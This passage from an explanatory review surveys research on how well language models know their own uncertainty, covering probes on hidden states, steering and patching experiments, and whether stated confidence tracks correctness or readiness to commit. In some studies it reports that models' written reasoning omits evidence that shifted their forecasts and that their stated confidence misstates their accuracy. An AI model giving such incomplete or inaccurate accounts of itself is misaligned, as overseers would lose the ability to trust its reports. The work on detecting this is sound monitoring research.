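The bigger practical difficulty is that a choice depends on more than uncertainty. A monkey that opts out too often loses food, and a model's training may have made it generally reluctant to delegate. Some models rarely handed over a question even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always answered more questions themselves than they should have. Only one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points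 on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones generally did better.

A model's choices can also conflict with its stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues offered models one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. Answering gains points on average if the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Either the models overstated their confidence or they did not follow the scoring rule, and the choices alone are not enough to tell which.

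### Errors that a model repeats

A model that is consistently wrong, like Mira about New York, looks certain by all these measures. Its token probability is high, its repeated answers agree, and in the Delegate Game it would have no reason to pass the question on.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect a different kind of error, which they call confabulation. The model gives a wrong answer more or less at random and would probably give another on the next attempt. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

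*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama 3 model gave the same answer ten times out of ten for about 12% of its hallucinations (false or unsupported answers) on one set of questions. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. This might reveal slight uncertainty that sampling rarely shows, but it should help little when the model has learned a fact wrong. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the Delegate Game, describes a similar weakness in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which tended to be either confident and wrong or unsure and right.

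A model that delegates a question because it looks hard may occasionally avoid a consistent error by luck. Asking about the same fact in different ways is more promising, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it as an extension of their method. A model that always places New York north of Rome might still give the correct latitudes, about 41 degrees for New York and 42 for Rome, if asked for each separately. The contradiction would expose an error that repeating the original question could not.

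## Reading uncertainty from a model's hidden states

A model that repeats the same mistake looks certain from its answers alone. Its hidden states might still differ from those that lead to a right answer, and researchers train probes to find out. Many probes separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Researchers have a harder time establishing what the probes detect, because the topic and difficulty of a question also shape the hidden states, and both can predict errors without indicating the model's own uncertainty.

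### Building a probe

To build a probe, a researcher puts a few thousand questions to a model and saves a hidden state for each, often the one at the last token of the question. She marks every answer right or wrong. She then fits a logistic regression, a formula that turns the numbers in a hidden state into a probability that the answer is right:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

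Here x₁ to xₙ are the n numbers in the hidden state, each rescaled by subtracting its average over the training answers and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights w₁ to wₙ set how much each number counts and whether a higher value raises or lowers z. The constant b moves z by the same amount for every answer, and p is the predicted probability. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5 after rescaling, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6 and b = 0.1, then z would be 0.96 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 1.36, and p would be about 80%.

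Fitting the probe means finding the weights that give the lowest average penalty on the training answers. Sarfati and colleagues use the standard penalty, in which y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

penalty = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the probe predicts a 90% chance that an answer is right, the log loss is 0.11 when the answer is right and 2.30 when it is wrong. Because the penalty for confident mistakes is so large, training pushes the probe's probabilities towards the actual share of right answers. Training the probe does not change the language model.

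The researcher has to test the probe on new questions. In Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), each hidden state contained 2,048 numbers, enough for a regression to fit a few hundred answers by coincidence, so Kazei compressed each one to 16 numbers before fitting. Another safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels. When Sarfati and colleagues did this, its scores fell to about chance, as expected.

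Subtler mistakes can remain despite both precautions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes several from earlier versions of the same work. In one, a random split put examples built from the same question into both the training and test data. In another, a limit on answer length corrupted the labels. With a limit of 224 tokens, only 60.6% of the model's answers to a set of maths problems counted as right. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of its complete answers counted as right. A probe trained on the first set of labels would partly have learned to predict which answers were too long.

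The position at which a probe reads also matters. Kirin's early probes read everything up to the line where the model was supposed to give its final answer, but on a logic task, 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. A probe that reads this late may be checking an answer already in the text rather than anticipating one.

### Stated and probed confidence in forecasts

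Sarfati and colleagues tested probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, usually with a few articles as evidence. The model answered each of 302 questions ten times, each time giving its reasoning, an answer and a probability that the answer was right. The probe combined the hidden states at layer 21 across the prompt and the reasoning. The researchers also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

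| Model | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

For the forecasting model, the probe halved the calibration error but did not separate right forecasts from wrong ones any better. The stated probabilities ranked the forecasts usefully, but the high ones were too high. Forecasts stated at about 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at about 75% came true 44% of the time.

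Anyone who knows those figures can correct the stated probabilities without a probe, by replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%. This correction, called recalibration, needs only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and it leaves the AUROC at 0.758 as long as it preserves the order of the forecasts. The comparison was uneven because the probe had already learned from tens of thousands of such outcomes, while the stated probabilities were uncorrected.

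The researchers recalibrated stated confidence in a separate test on competition maths, using a model trained to report calibrated confidence. The recalibrated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities.

A probe can improve the ranking of forecasts, which recalibration can't do. On the two GLM models, the probe ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did. Part of the gap could come from reasoning that already contained a draft answer or a probability. After the researchers removed those cases, the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and by 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the confidence interval for GLM-4.7-Flash just included zero.

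Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give an extreme example of an apparently internal problem that can mostly be fixed by correcting the output. They asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half the conclusions did not follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" already separated them at 0.89. The "yes" score was always higher, even for invalid conclusions. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model from the same family, the probe's advantage over the output scores was 0.008, compared with 0.076 in the small model.

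### Forecast changes missing from the written reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also used their probe to check whether the forecasting model's written reasoning reflected the evidence behind a forecast. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt and had the model forecast again, making 1,303 removals across 354 questions. For each removal, they measured how much the stated probability and the reasoning changed, beyond the differences expected between two runs of the same prompt.

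Changes in the reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in the stated probability (0.215). In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning showed no change beyond the usual variation. The probe's reading correlated more strongly with the stated probability (0.565), but that figure is not strictly comparable because it also includes 489 tests in which the researchers inserted a misleading article instead of removing a real one. In the 107 cases where the reasoning did not change, the probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time.

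The test is about omissions in the reasoning, not a false confidence level, although the researchers call the probe a lie detector. The stated probability moved in every case, so a user who compared the two forecasts could have seen the change without a probe. Some of the movement may also be chance, since each stated probability was an average of only three runs. Still, the result shows that a probe can detect a change that the explanation leaves out. A user who sees only one forecast and its reasoning can't otherwise tell how much a missing article would have mattered, although the probe would also need a second run to show this.

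### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

A probe can detect that something has gone wrong without being able to predict whether the answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models arithmetic problems that took two to four steps. In some problems, they replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 3 and 3 instead of multiplying them, and had the model continue from there. They count five models, but two of these are the same model with and without extended reasoning.

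Probes distinguished prompts with a planted error from matching prompts without one, with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. But without extended reasoning, the models never expressed doubt in their answers unless asked. When asked for a confidence score, they mostly gave one of two extreme values, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as those with low ones.

Two controls support the detection result. When the researchers kept every version of a problem out of the training data before testing on it, the AUROC changed by at most 0.003. When they trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on a fifth, the AUROC stayed above 0.91. But the planted errors were partly detectable from the tokens alone. In one model, a probe reached about 0.91 from the average of the prompt's token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer processes them.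 A wrong unit or a number ten times too large may be easy to spot this way.

The same probes did about as well as chance at predicting which planted errors would spoil the final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Goel and colleagues counted an answer as spoiled only if the model got the problem right without the error. The models did so on at most 31% of problems, so the comparison had few cases. The probes had also been trained to detect errors, and every case in the comparison contained one. A probe trained directly on the outcomes might have done better. The hidden states may therefore still contain the information, but the result does show that a probe's high accuracy on one label is little evidence of its accuracy on another.

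Goel and colleagues then tried three ways of responding when the probe flagged an error. Telling Qwen2.5-3B to recheck its work changed nothing on 65 problems. Having it redo the previous step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. This helped most with wrong units and did net harm with confused percentages. The third method generated several continuations and kept the one the probe scored least like an error. It corrected four answers and made one wrong, and in Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four and made none wrong. This was the safest of the three methods, but it corrected few answers and inference took about ten times as much computation.

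### Question difficulty as a shortcut

A probe, like a model in the Delegate Game, could succeed just by detecting questions that look hard. Researchers test for this by comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the text, such as one that counts the words in each question.

Ghosh and colleagues made this comparison in a study that treated stated confidence, probes and repeated answers as measurements to validate. Their probes predicted whether a model's ten answers to a question would vary more than usual, not whether its answer was right. For factual questions, the probes usually beat chance within the first 5% of the model's layers. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, a probe at that depth did no better than the word counts. For example, one model's early probe had an AUROC of 0.864, while the word counts had 0.882.

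Deeper layers did contain more information, and the best layer beat the word counts in all 11 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13. This comparison favours the probe, because the researchers picked the best of 21 layers and had excluded combinations in which no layer beat the word counts. The probe's readings barely correlated with stated confidence (0.086), but the correlation rose to 0.83 after the researchers calibrated both measures separately for each combination. They attribute most of that increase to differences in difficulty between the question sets, so such differences can produce a high correlation between a probe and stated confidence.

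How much a probe seems to add depends heavily on the text baseline it is compared with. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe predicted whether a program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.657 for prompt length. But length is a weak baseline. On another set of programming problems, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.64 for length, 0.86 for a classifier based on words and 0.91 for the probe, all for the same small model. The words alone therefore provided most of the probe's apparent gain over length.

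Kazei used four text baselines, the strongest of which also included the question's topic and expected difficulty. On a purpose-built set of 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best baseline by at most three percentage points in predicting which answers were right, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on two standard sets of factual questions, the margin was 21 to 25 points. Models of similar size can evidently differ widely in how much their hidden states add to the baseline predictions.

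Villuri and colleagues found that, for free-form answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer text matched or beat probes on new data. This would help anyone without access to hidden states, but it weakens the case that the probes had found information that isn't visible in the text.

The cleanest way to rule out question difficulty as the explanation for a probe's success is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Kirin did this with a small model that runs its layers four times on every token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning in answers that had not yet reached a conclusion. Across logic questions, it predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second set of questions, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe. But when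 one answer to a question was right and another wrong, the probe gave the right one a higher score 74% of the time.

Even this does not prove the signal was hidden, because a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens of text did about as well. Some of the difference was therefore probably visible in the reasoning. The comparison also covers only 73 pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 84%. The test gave no clear result on school maths problems or on another version of the model.

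### Information specific to one model

Problems that are hard for people are not always hard for a model, so probes can be tested on each kind of difficulty separately. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this with about 4,000 problems from a maths competition for which they had both students' results and the models' own success rates. Using hidden states from the end of the question, probes predicted how hard students found a problem (correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) more accurately than they predicted how often the model itself would succeed (0.40 to 0.64). But the probes trained on a model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' results did, so they had learned more than human difficulty.

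Probes became less accurate when a model reasoned for longer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC of a probe read before the answer fell from 0.78 to 0.64 between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. A non-linear probe recovered most of the loss in this test but did much worse in another, so it is unclear how much information remained in the hidden states. A hidden state from before the reasoning presumably cannot show a mistake the model makes partway through.

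In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes rely on model-specific information by training them on a different model's hidden states. For example, they used Llama's hidden states to predict whether Qwen would answer the same questions correctly. These probes mostly did about as well as probes trained on Qwen's own hidden states. That would be surprising if the Qwen-trained probes got their accuracy mainly from Qwen's own uncertainty.

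The models tended to get the same questions right, however, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a signal that predicts Llama's success also tends to predict Qwen's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual ones, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness slightly but consistently better than another model's did. When the comparison included a larger model, the advantage in AUROC for the three smaller ones was between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. It grew in the deeper layers, as one would expect if it depended on whether the model had retrieved a fact. There was no advantage on maths problems. Correctness probes therefore seem to pick up mostly information that any capable model would represent about a question, plus a modest amount specific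 to the model being probed when the question is factual.

A model-specific signal may also reflect whether the model judges its answer to be right, rather than whether the answer is right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected one right and one wrong answer to each of many questions and asked the model to judge each answer. The model's judgments were usually correct, but Lu focused on the exceptions, which were wrong answers that the model accepted and right answers that it rejected.

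If a probe tracks correctness, it should score right answers that the model rejected higher than wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu found a direction in the hidden states by subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones, without using the model's verdicts. Along this direction, the endorsed wrong answers scored higher than the rejected right ones in all eight tests on a new subject, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874. Lu used hidden states from before the model was asked for its verdict, so the question could not have produced the effect.

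A probe of this kind would give Mira's answer about New York a high score, because she believes it. It also offers little independent protection against a mistaken self-report, since it largely predicts what the model would say about its own answer. Lu selected confident verdicts and questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often a probe is wrong in ordinary use. Whether accuracy and stated confidence have separate directions in the hidden states depends on where stated confidence comes from.

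### New subjects

Probes transfer best between sets of factual questions, so a probe trained once may not work on everything people ask. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia, using the model's hidden state before it began its answer. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes predicted success on other kinds of factual question better than the models' stated confidence did, but they did poorly on maths.

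Other studies found worse transfer to new data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks mostly rely on nearly unrelated directions and generally fail on a new task. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), both simple probes and more elaborate detectors performed close to randomly outside their training data, even on similar question-answering tasks. *PARALLAX* (2026) also found poor transfer between text collections, and every method scored about 0.50 on a legal collection.

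How well a probe works on new questions depends on the model as well as the subject. In Kazei's tests, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing the most common outcome when applied to a different set of questions. In the other two models, the advantage collapsed.

One explanation for the pattern is that probes for factual questions detect whether the model has recalled something. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect recall, not truth. Ashuach and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that a model's internal states look the same whether it retrieves the right fact or the wrong one. Most trivia questions depend on recall, but it matters less in a maths problem, where the model might recall every fact it needs and still make a mistake.

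A probe that transfers to a new subject may still be tracking the model's verdicts rather than correctness. Lu separated the part of the signal that followed the verdicts from the part that followed correctness. Where the two conflicted, the verdict part transferred between maths and questions about film actors, with AUROCs between 0.572 and 0.928. The correctness part scored between 0.167 and 0.441, which is worse than chance.

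The problem is milder for forecasts. When Sarfati and colleagues applied their probe to questions based on Al Jazeera's reporting, its calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.140. Stated confidence was worse, with an error of 0.178 and an AUROC of only 0.587. A probe can be much less well calibrated on new material and still be a better guide than stated confidence, but confirming this requires a test on labelled answers from that material.

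### How many flagged answers are wrong

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more, and 150 of them are wrong. A moderately accurate probe flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It therefore flags 90 wrong answers and 170 right ones, so 35% of the flagged answers are wrong. Of the 740 unflagged answers, 60 are wrong, or 8%.

Most flags are therefore false alarms, but reviewing the 260 flagged answers would still find 90 errors, whereas 260 answers chosen at random would be expected to contain 39. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78, similar to those of the forecasting probes. That may be optimistic here because all the answers in the example already have high stated confidence. A probe whose scores mostly track stated confidence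 would separate right from wrong answers less well in this group than among answers in general.

The value of a flag also depends on how common errors are and on whether the probe works for the subject at hand:

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Total flags | Flags that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60% | 20% | 260 | 35% | 8% |
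| 20 | 60% | 20% | 208 | 6% | 1% |
| 150 | 20% | 20% | 200 | 15% | 15% |

In the second row, the probe is as accurate as before but the model makes far fewer mistakes, so 196 of the 208 flags are false alarms. In the third row, the subject is new and the probe does no better than chance. It still produces 200 flags, and nobody can tell from that number that they have become meaningless. Someone has to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged answers to find out. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors, and the best setting depends on how much harm each does.

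### Who can read the hidden states

Anyone with suitable hardware can train a probe on a model whose weights are public, but only the developer and those it gives access to can train one on a closed model. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their ethics statement. Customers of closed models therefore depend on the developer to run the check and report how well it works.

Outsiders can run a closed model's text through an open model and train a probe on the open model's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) did this to detect unsupported statements in text from several models, two of them closed. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.859, averaged over task types. Each probe works only with the open model it was trained on, and users whose texts contain errors at a different rate have to set their own threshold. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*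 (2025) found that probes could detect invented content in other models' text nearly as well as in text from the model they were trained on, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC.

This is a second opinion on the text, like measuring a listener's pupils to find out whether the speaker is unsure. The listener may well notice a doubtful claim, but the measurement cannot show a doubt that the speaker felt but did not express.

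## Where a model's stated confidence comes from

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about whether an answer is right, but not that the model uses this information when it states its confidence. Similarly, a car gets lighter as it burns petrol, so its weight could predict the fuel gauge's reading, but the gauge does not work by weighing the car. To find out what affects a model's stated confidence, researchers change its hidden states and check whether the confidence it states also changes.

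A model's stated confidence could be a noisy copy of its internal estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. It could also reflect how ready the model is to stand by the answer, which is related to whether the answer is right but distinct from it. Or it could be a habit of speech learned in training, much as a person might say "95%" because they like to sound decisive.

Pure habit is the easiest explanation to rule out, because a model that gave every answer the same confidence rating could not reach the AUROCs above 0.9 that Meyer and colleagues found. A milder habit, such as adding a few points to every rating, is harder to spot because it barely changes the order of the ratings.

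### Steering and patching

Steering starts with two groups of questions, one on which the model stated high confidence and one on which it stated low confidence. The researcher averages the hidden states in each group, at one layer and position, and subtracts the low average from the high one. The result is a direction v. While the model processes a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the hidden state h and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

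h′ = h + αv

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), their difference v would be (2, −1). With α = 0.5, adding αv to a hidden state of (2, 2) would give (3, 1.5). If positive values of α raise the rating and negative values lower it, something along the direction of v affects the rating.

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. The researcher first runs the model normally and saves its hidden states. She then damages the input, for example by blanking out the answer, so that the confidence rating drops sharply. She repeats the damaged run but puts back one saved state. If the rating recovers, that state carried enough information to restore it. She can also overwrite one state in a normal run with an average, to see whether the rating depends on that state.

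Both methods need controls, because a large enough change to almost any hidden state will disrupt a model. Researchers also make the same change at neighbouring positions or in random directions. The white noise that widened people's pupils without affecting their confidence was a comparable intervention.

### A signal that forms before anyone asks

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind used these methods on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. Information in a language model flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the hidden state at the line break cannot reflect the instructions that follow it. If changing that state changes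 the rating, the model computed something relevant to confidence before it was asked for a rating.

Steering at the line break raised and lowered the ratings, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering had no effect one token after the line break or at the position from which the model starts its answer.

For the patching test, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the model's confidence ratings fell to the lowest category. Restoring the line-break state alone brought back part of the original confidence. The researchers also moved line-break states between questions. When the state came from a low-confidence question, the model rated a high-confidence answer lower, although the prompt had not changed. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the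 state carried more than the content of the answer.

Researchers also tested where the information behind the rating comes from by blocking attention, the mechanism through which positions in a model draw on earlier ones. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the colon to the line break changed up to 21%. The model therefore seems to retrieve an assessment it has already made instead of examining the answer again.

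Most ratings stayed the same when the link was blocked, so the information must also travel by other routes. With a longer prompt, blocking the same link made no difference, perhaps because the information travelled through the hundred or so tokens in between. The main pattern also appeared on other question sets, in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and, with some exceptions, in the reasoning model Magistral Small.

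Kumaran and colleagues could decode stated confidence from several positions where steering had no effect on it, so probes alone are not enough to show where that confidence comes from.

These results rule out the possibility that the model rates its confidence out of habit, regardless of its answer. The model is also unlikely to be just copying its token probabilities, because six measures based on them together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the line-break state explained 38%. But the experiments defined high and low confidence by the ratings the model later gave, so the results could reflect its readiness to stand by an answer as easily as an estimate of accuracy.

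### What the hidden state adds to the report

If a model's stated confidence is a noisy copy of a hidden state, that state should predict things the stated confidence misses. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, 2026) gave Gemma 3 27B its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then let it answer again. The model labeled 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

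Among the wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence did better (0.74), and a probe on the line-break state did better still (0.96). The state therefore contained much more information about whether the model would reject an answer than its stated confidence did.

The probe could also predict whether the model's replacement for a wrong answer would be right, which is more relevant to checking answers because a verdict can be wrong. Its AUROC was 0.61, while the model's stated confidence and other behaviour were not useful predictors. This is modest support for the idea that the hidden state contains knowledge missing from the model's self-report.

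Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in their abstention study. In Gemma 3 27B, the hidden state just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% in token probability. Yet it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for token probability.

### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain good estimates of their accuracy but fail to express them. They studied three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and used the share of right answers as its accuracy on that question. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe found a single direction in the hidden states that correlated with accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned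 confidence. A second probe predicted the rating the model gave when asked to estimate its chance of solving a problem instead of solving it.

The weights of each probe form a direction, and the cosine of the angle between two directions a and b shows how closely they align:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

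Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so a cosine near zero means only that the probes were no more aligned than chance. Miao and Ungar checked this with groups of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the groups was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as the 79 degrees between random groups.

Directions at right angles can still carry related signals. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, and both rise when a question is easy. A probe that reads only the first number is at right angles to a probe that reads only the second, but their readings rise and fall together. A right angle between a probe for stated confidence and a probe for accuracy therefore shows that they use different features of the hidden state, but it doesn't show that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

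The result also depends on the method. The two probes came from different prompts, one asking for a solution and one for a rating. When Miao and Ungar instead compared differences between averages, as in steering, the cosine reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating and −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. They suggest that reasoning interferes with the confidence signal. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the change in the request must have been enough to reverse the relationship.

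The researchers built a steering direction by contrasting hidden states for the same question under prompts that encouraged higher or lower confidence ratings. Adding it raised Mistral-7B's average rating on maths problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 23%. The effect was weaker in Qwen, whose ratings on trivia moved only between 46% and 68%. Directions built from maths problems also shifted ratings on other subjects. Because the prompts varied how confident the model was encouraged to sound while the question stayed the same, the direction may reflect how the model speaks more than how it assesses the problem, which would fit the habit reading.

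Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer each rating. This greatly reduced the calibration error on maths problems:

| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement shows that the probe's estimate was useful and that steering could make the model express it, but not that the model would normally have used that estimate. A developer with access to the probe could also skip the steering and show users the estimate directly.

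### Standing by an answer

In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues used steering to test whether confidence affects a model's choices. Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing two sets of 25 questions. In one set, the best answer was much more probable than declining, and in the other the gap was small. The model had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the sets did not differ in accuracy.

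On 500 new questions, the model declined to answer 28.2% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, as one would expect if the model was attempting harder questions.

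The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to the answer options and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice. This split is less informative than it looks because the software always printed the most probable option, so making the fifth option, declining, less probable relative to the others is almost the same as making the model decline less often. The researchers also based the steering direction partly on that option's probability. The experiment shows that a direction in the hidden states controls whether the model answers, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in the answer.

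Another part of the study shows how far a choice can depart from confidence. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold T, and fitted a formula to its choices. If c is the calibrated token probability of its answer in percent, the model was equally likely to answer or decline when

T ≈ 1.8c − 98

At a confidence of 80%, this gives a threshold of 46%. The model should have answered in that case, but it declined half the time, so its willingness to answer reflected general caution as well as confidence.

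*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence follows its accuracy or its willingness to commit to an answer. Four models first answered multiple-choice questions and, in a separate step, rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know." The first stage did not mention this choice, so the models could not have taken it into account when rating their confidence.

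Kumaran calculated how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model kept from those it withdrew. Subtracting the first AUROC from the second gives the "decision–truth gap":

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median decision–truth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in words | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence as a number | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
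| Calibrated token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |

The ranges cover four models on two sets of questions. The median for numerical ratings leaves out one case in which more than 98% of the ratings were 100. Token probability was better than stated confidence at finding errors. It predicted the later choice about as well as it predicted correctness, while stated confidence predicted the choice considerably better than correctness. This gap also appeared when Kumaran removed the warning "better to be safe than sorry" from the second prompt.

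If a model's stated confidence predicts its choices better than its errors, that gap alone doesn't show that the confidence measures readiness. Suppose a model honestly reports poor estimates of its accuracy and withdraws every answer it rates below 60%. Its ratings would perfectly predict which answers it withdraws and poorly predict which are wrong, but they would still be estimates of accuracy.

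Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Random error in the rating alone could not produce this result, because it would not affect the later choice.

A lasting error in the model's estimate of its own accuracy could also explain why its stated confidence predicts its later behaviour. Mira, for example, would rate her mistaken answer about New York highly and later stand by it. Even if we remove the part of her rating that reflects whether she is correct, her mistaken belief remains and still predicts that she will stand by the answer. The test cannot distinguish such an error from a separate signal of readiness. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of accuracy can still count as confidence, and claims only that stated confidence relates more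 closely to the model's later behaviour than to whether its answers are correct.

The gap was similar in four reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. But token probability lost its advantage, and stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of the seven combinations where token probability was available. This fits Ackerman's finding that token probabilities vary little once a model has finished its reasoning.

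### Decisions in Gemma's hidden states

Kumaran next examined Gemma 4 31B's hidden states immediately after its answer, before it received the second prompt. One probe predicted whether the model would later withdraw the answer (AUROC 0.94) much better than another predicted whether the answer was right (0.66). The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles (cosine −0.01). At the end of the question, before the model saw the answer options, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about whether it would withdraw its answer emerged later.

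The first probe's readings also fell into two clusters. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withdrew. The readings looked more like a decision already made than a gradual scale of confidence. A similar pattern appeared in Gemma 3.

To test whether the signal affected Gemma 4's choice to keep or withdraw an answer, Kumaran built one steering direction from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token probability. The two directions partly overlapped, with cosines of 0.35 to 0.48, so he removed the shared part from each. Steering towards low stated confidence then made the model withdraw more answers. Steering towards high stated confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already kept about 85% of its answers. The direction specific to token probability also changed the model's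 choices.

The hidden states behind stated confidence therefore contain something that can influence the later choice independently of token probability. This favours the readiness interpretation over the view that stated confidence is a noisy copy of the answer's probability. But the test covered 200 questions in one model, and a mistaken estimate of accuracy could have the same effect.

### Components that inflate the rating

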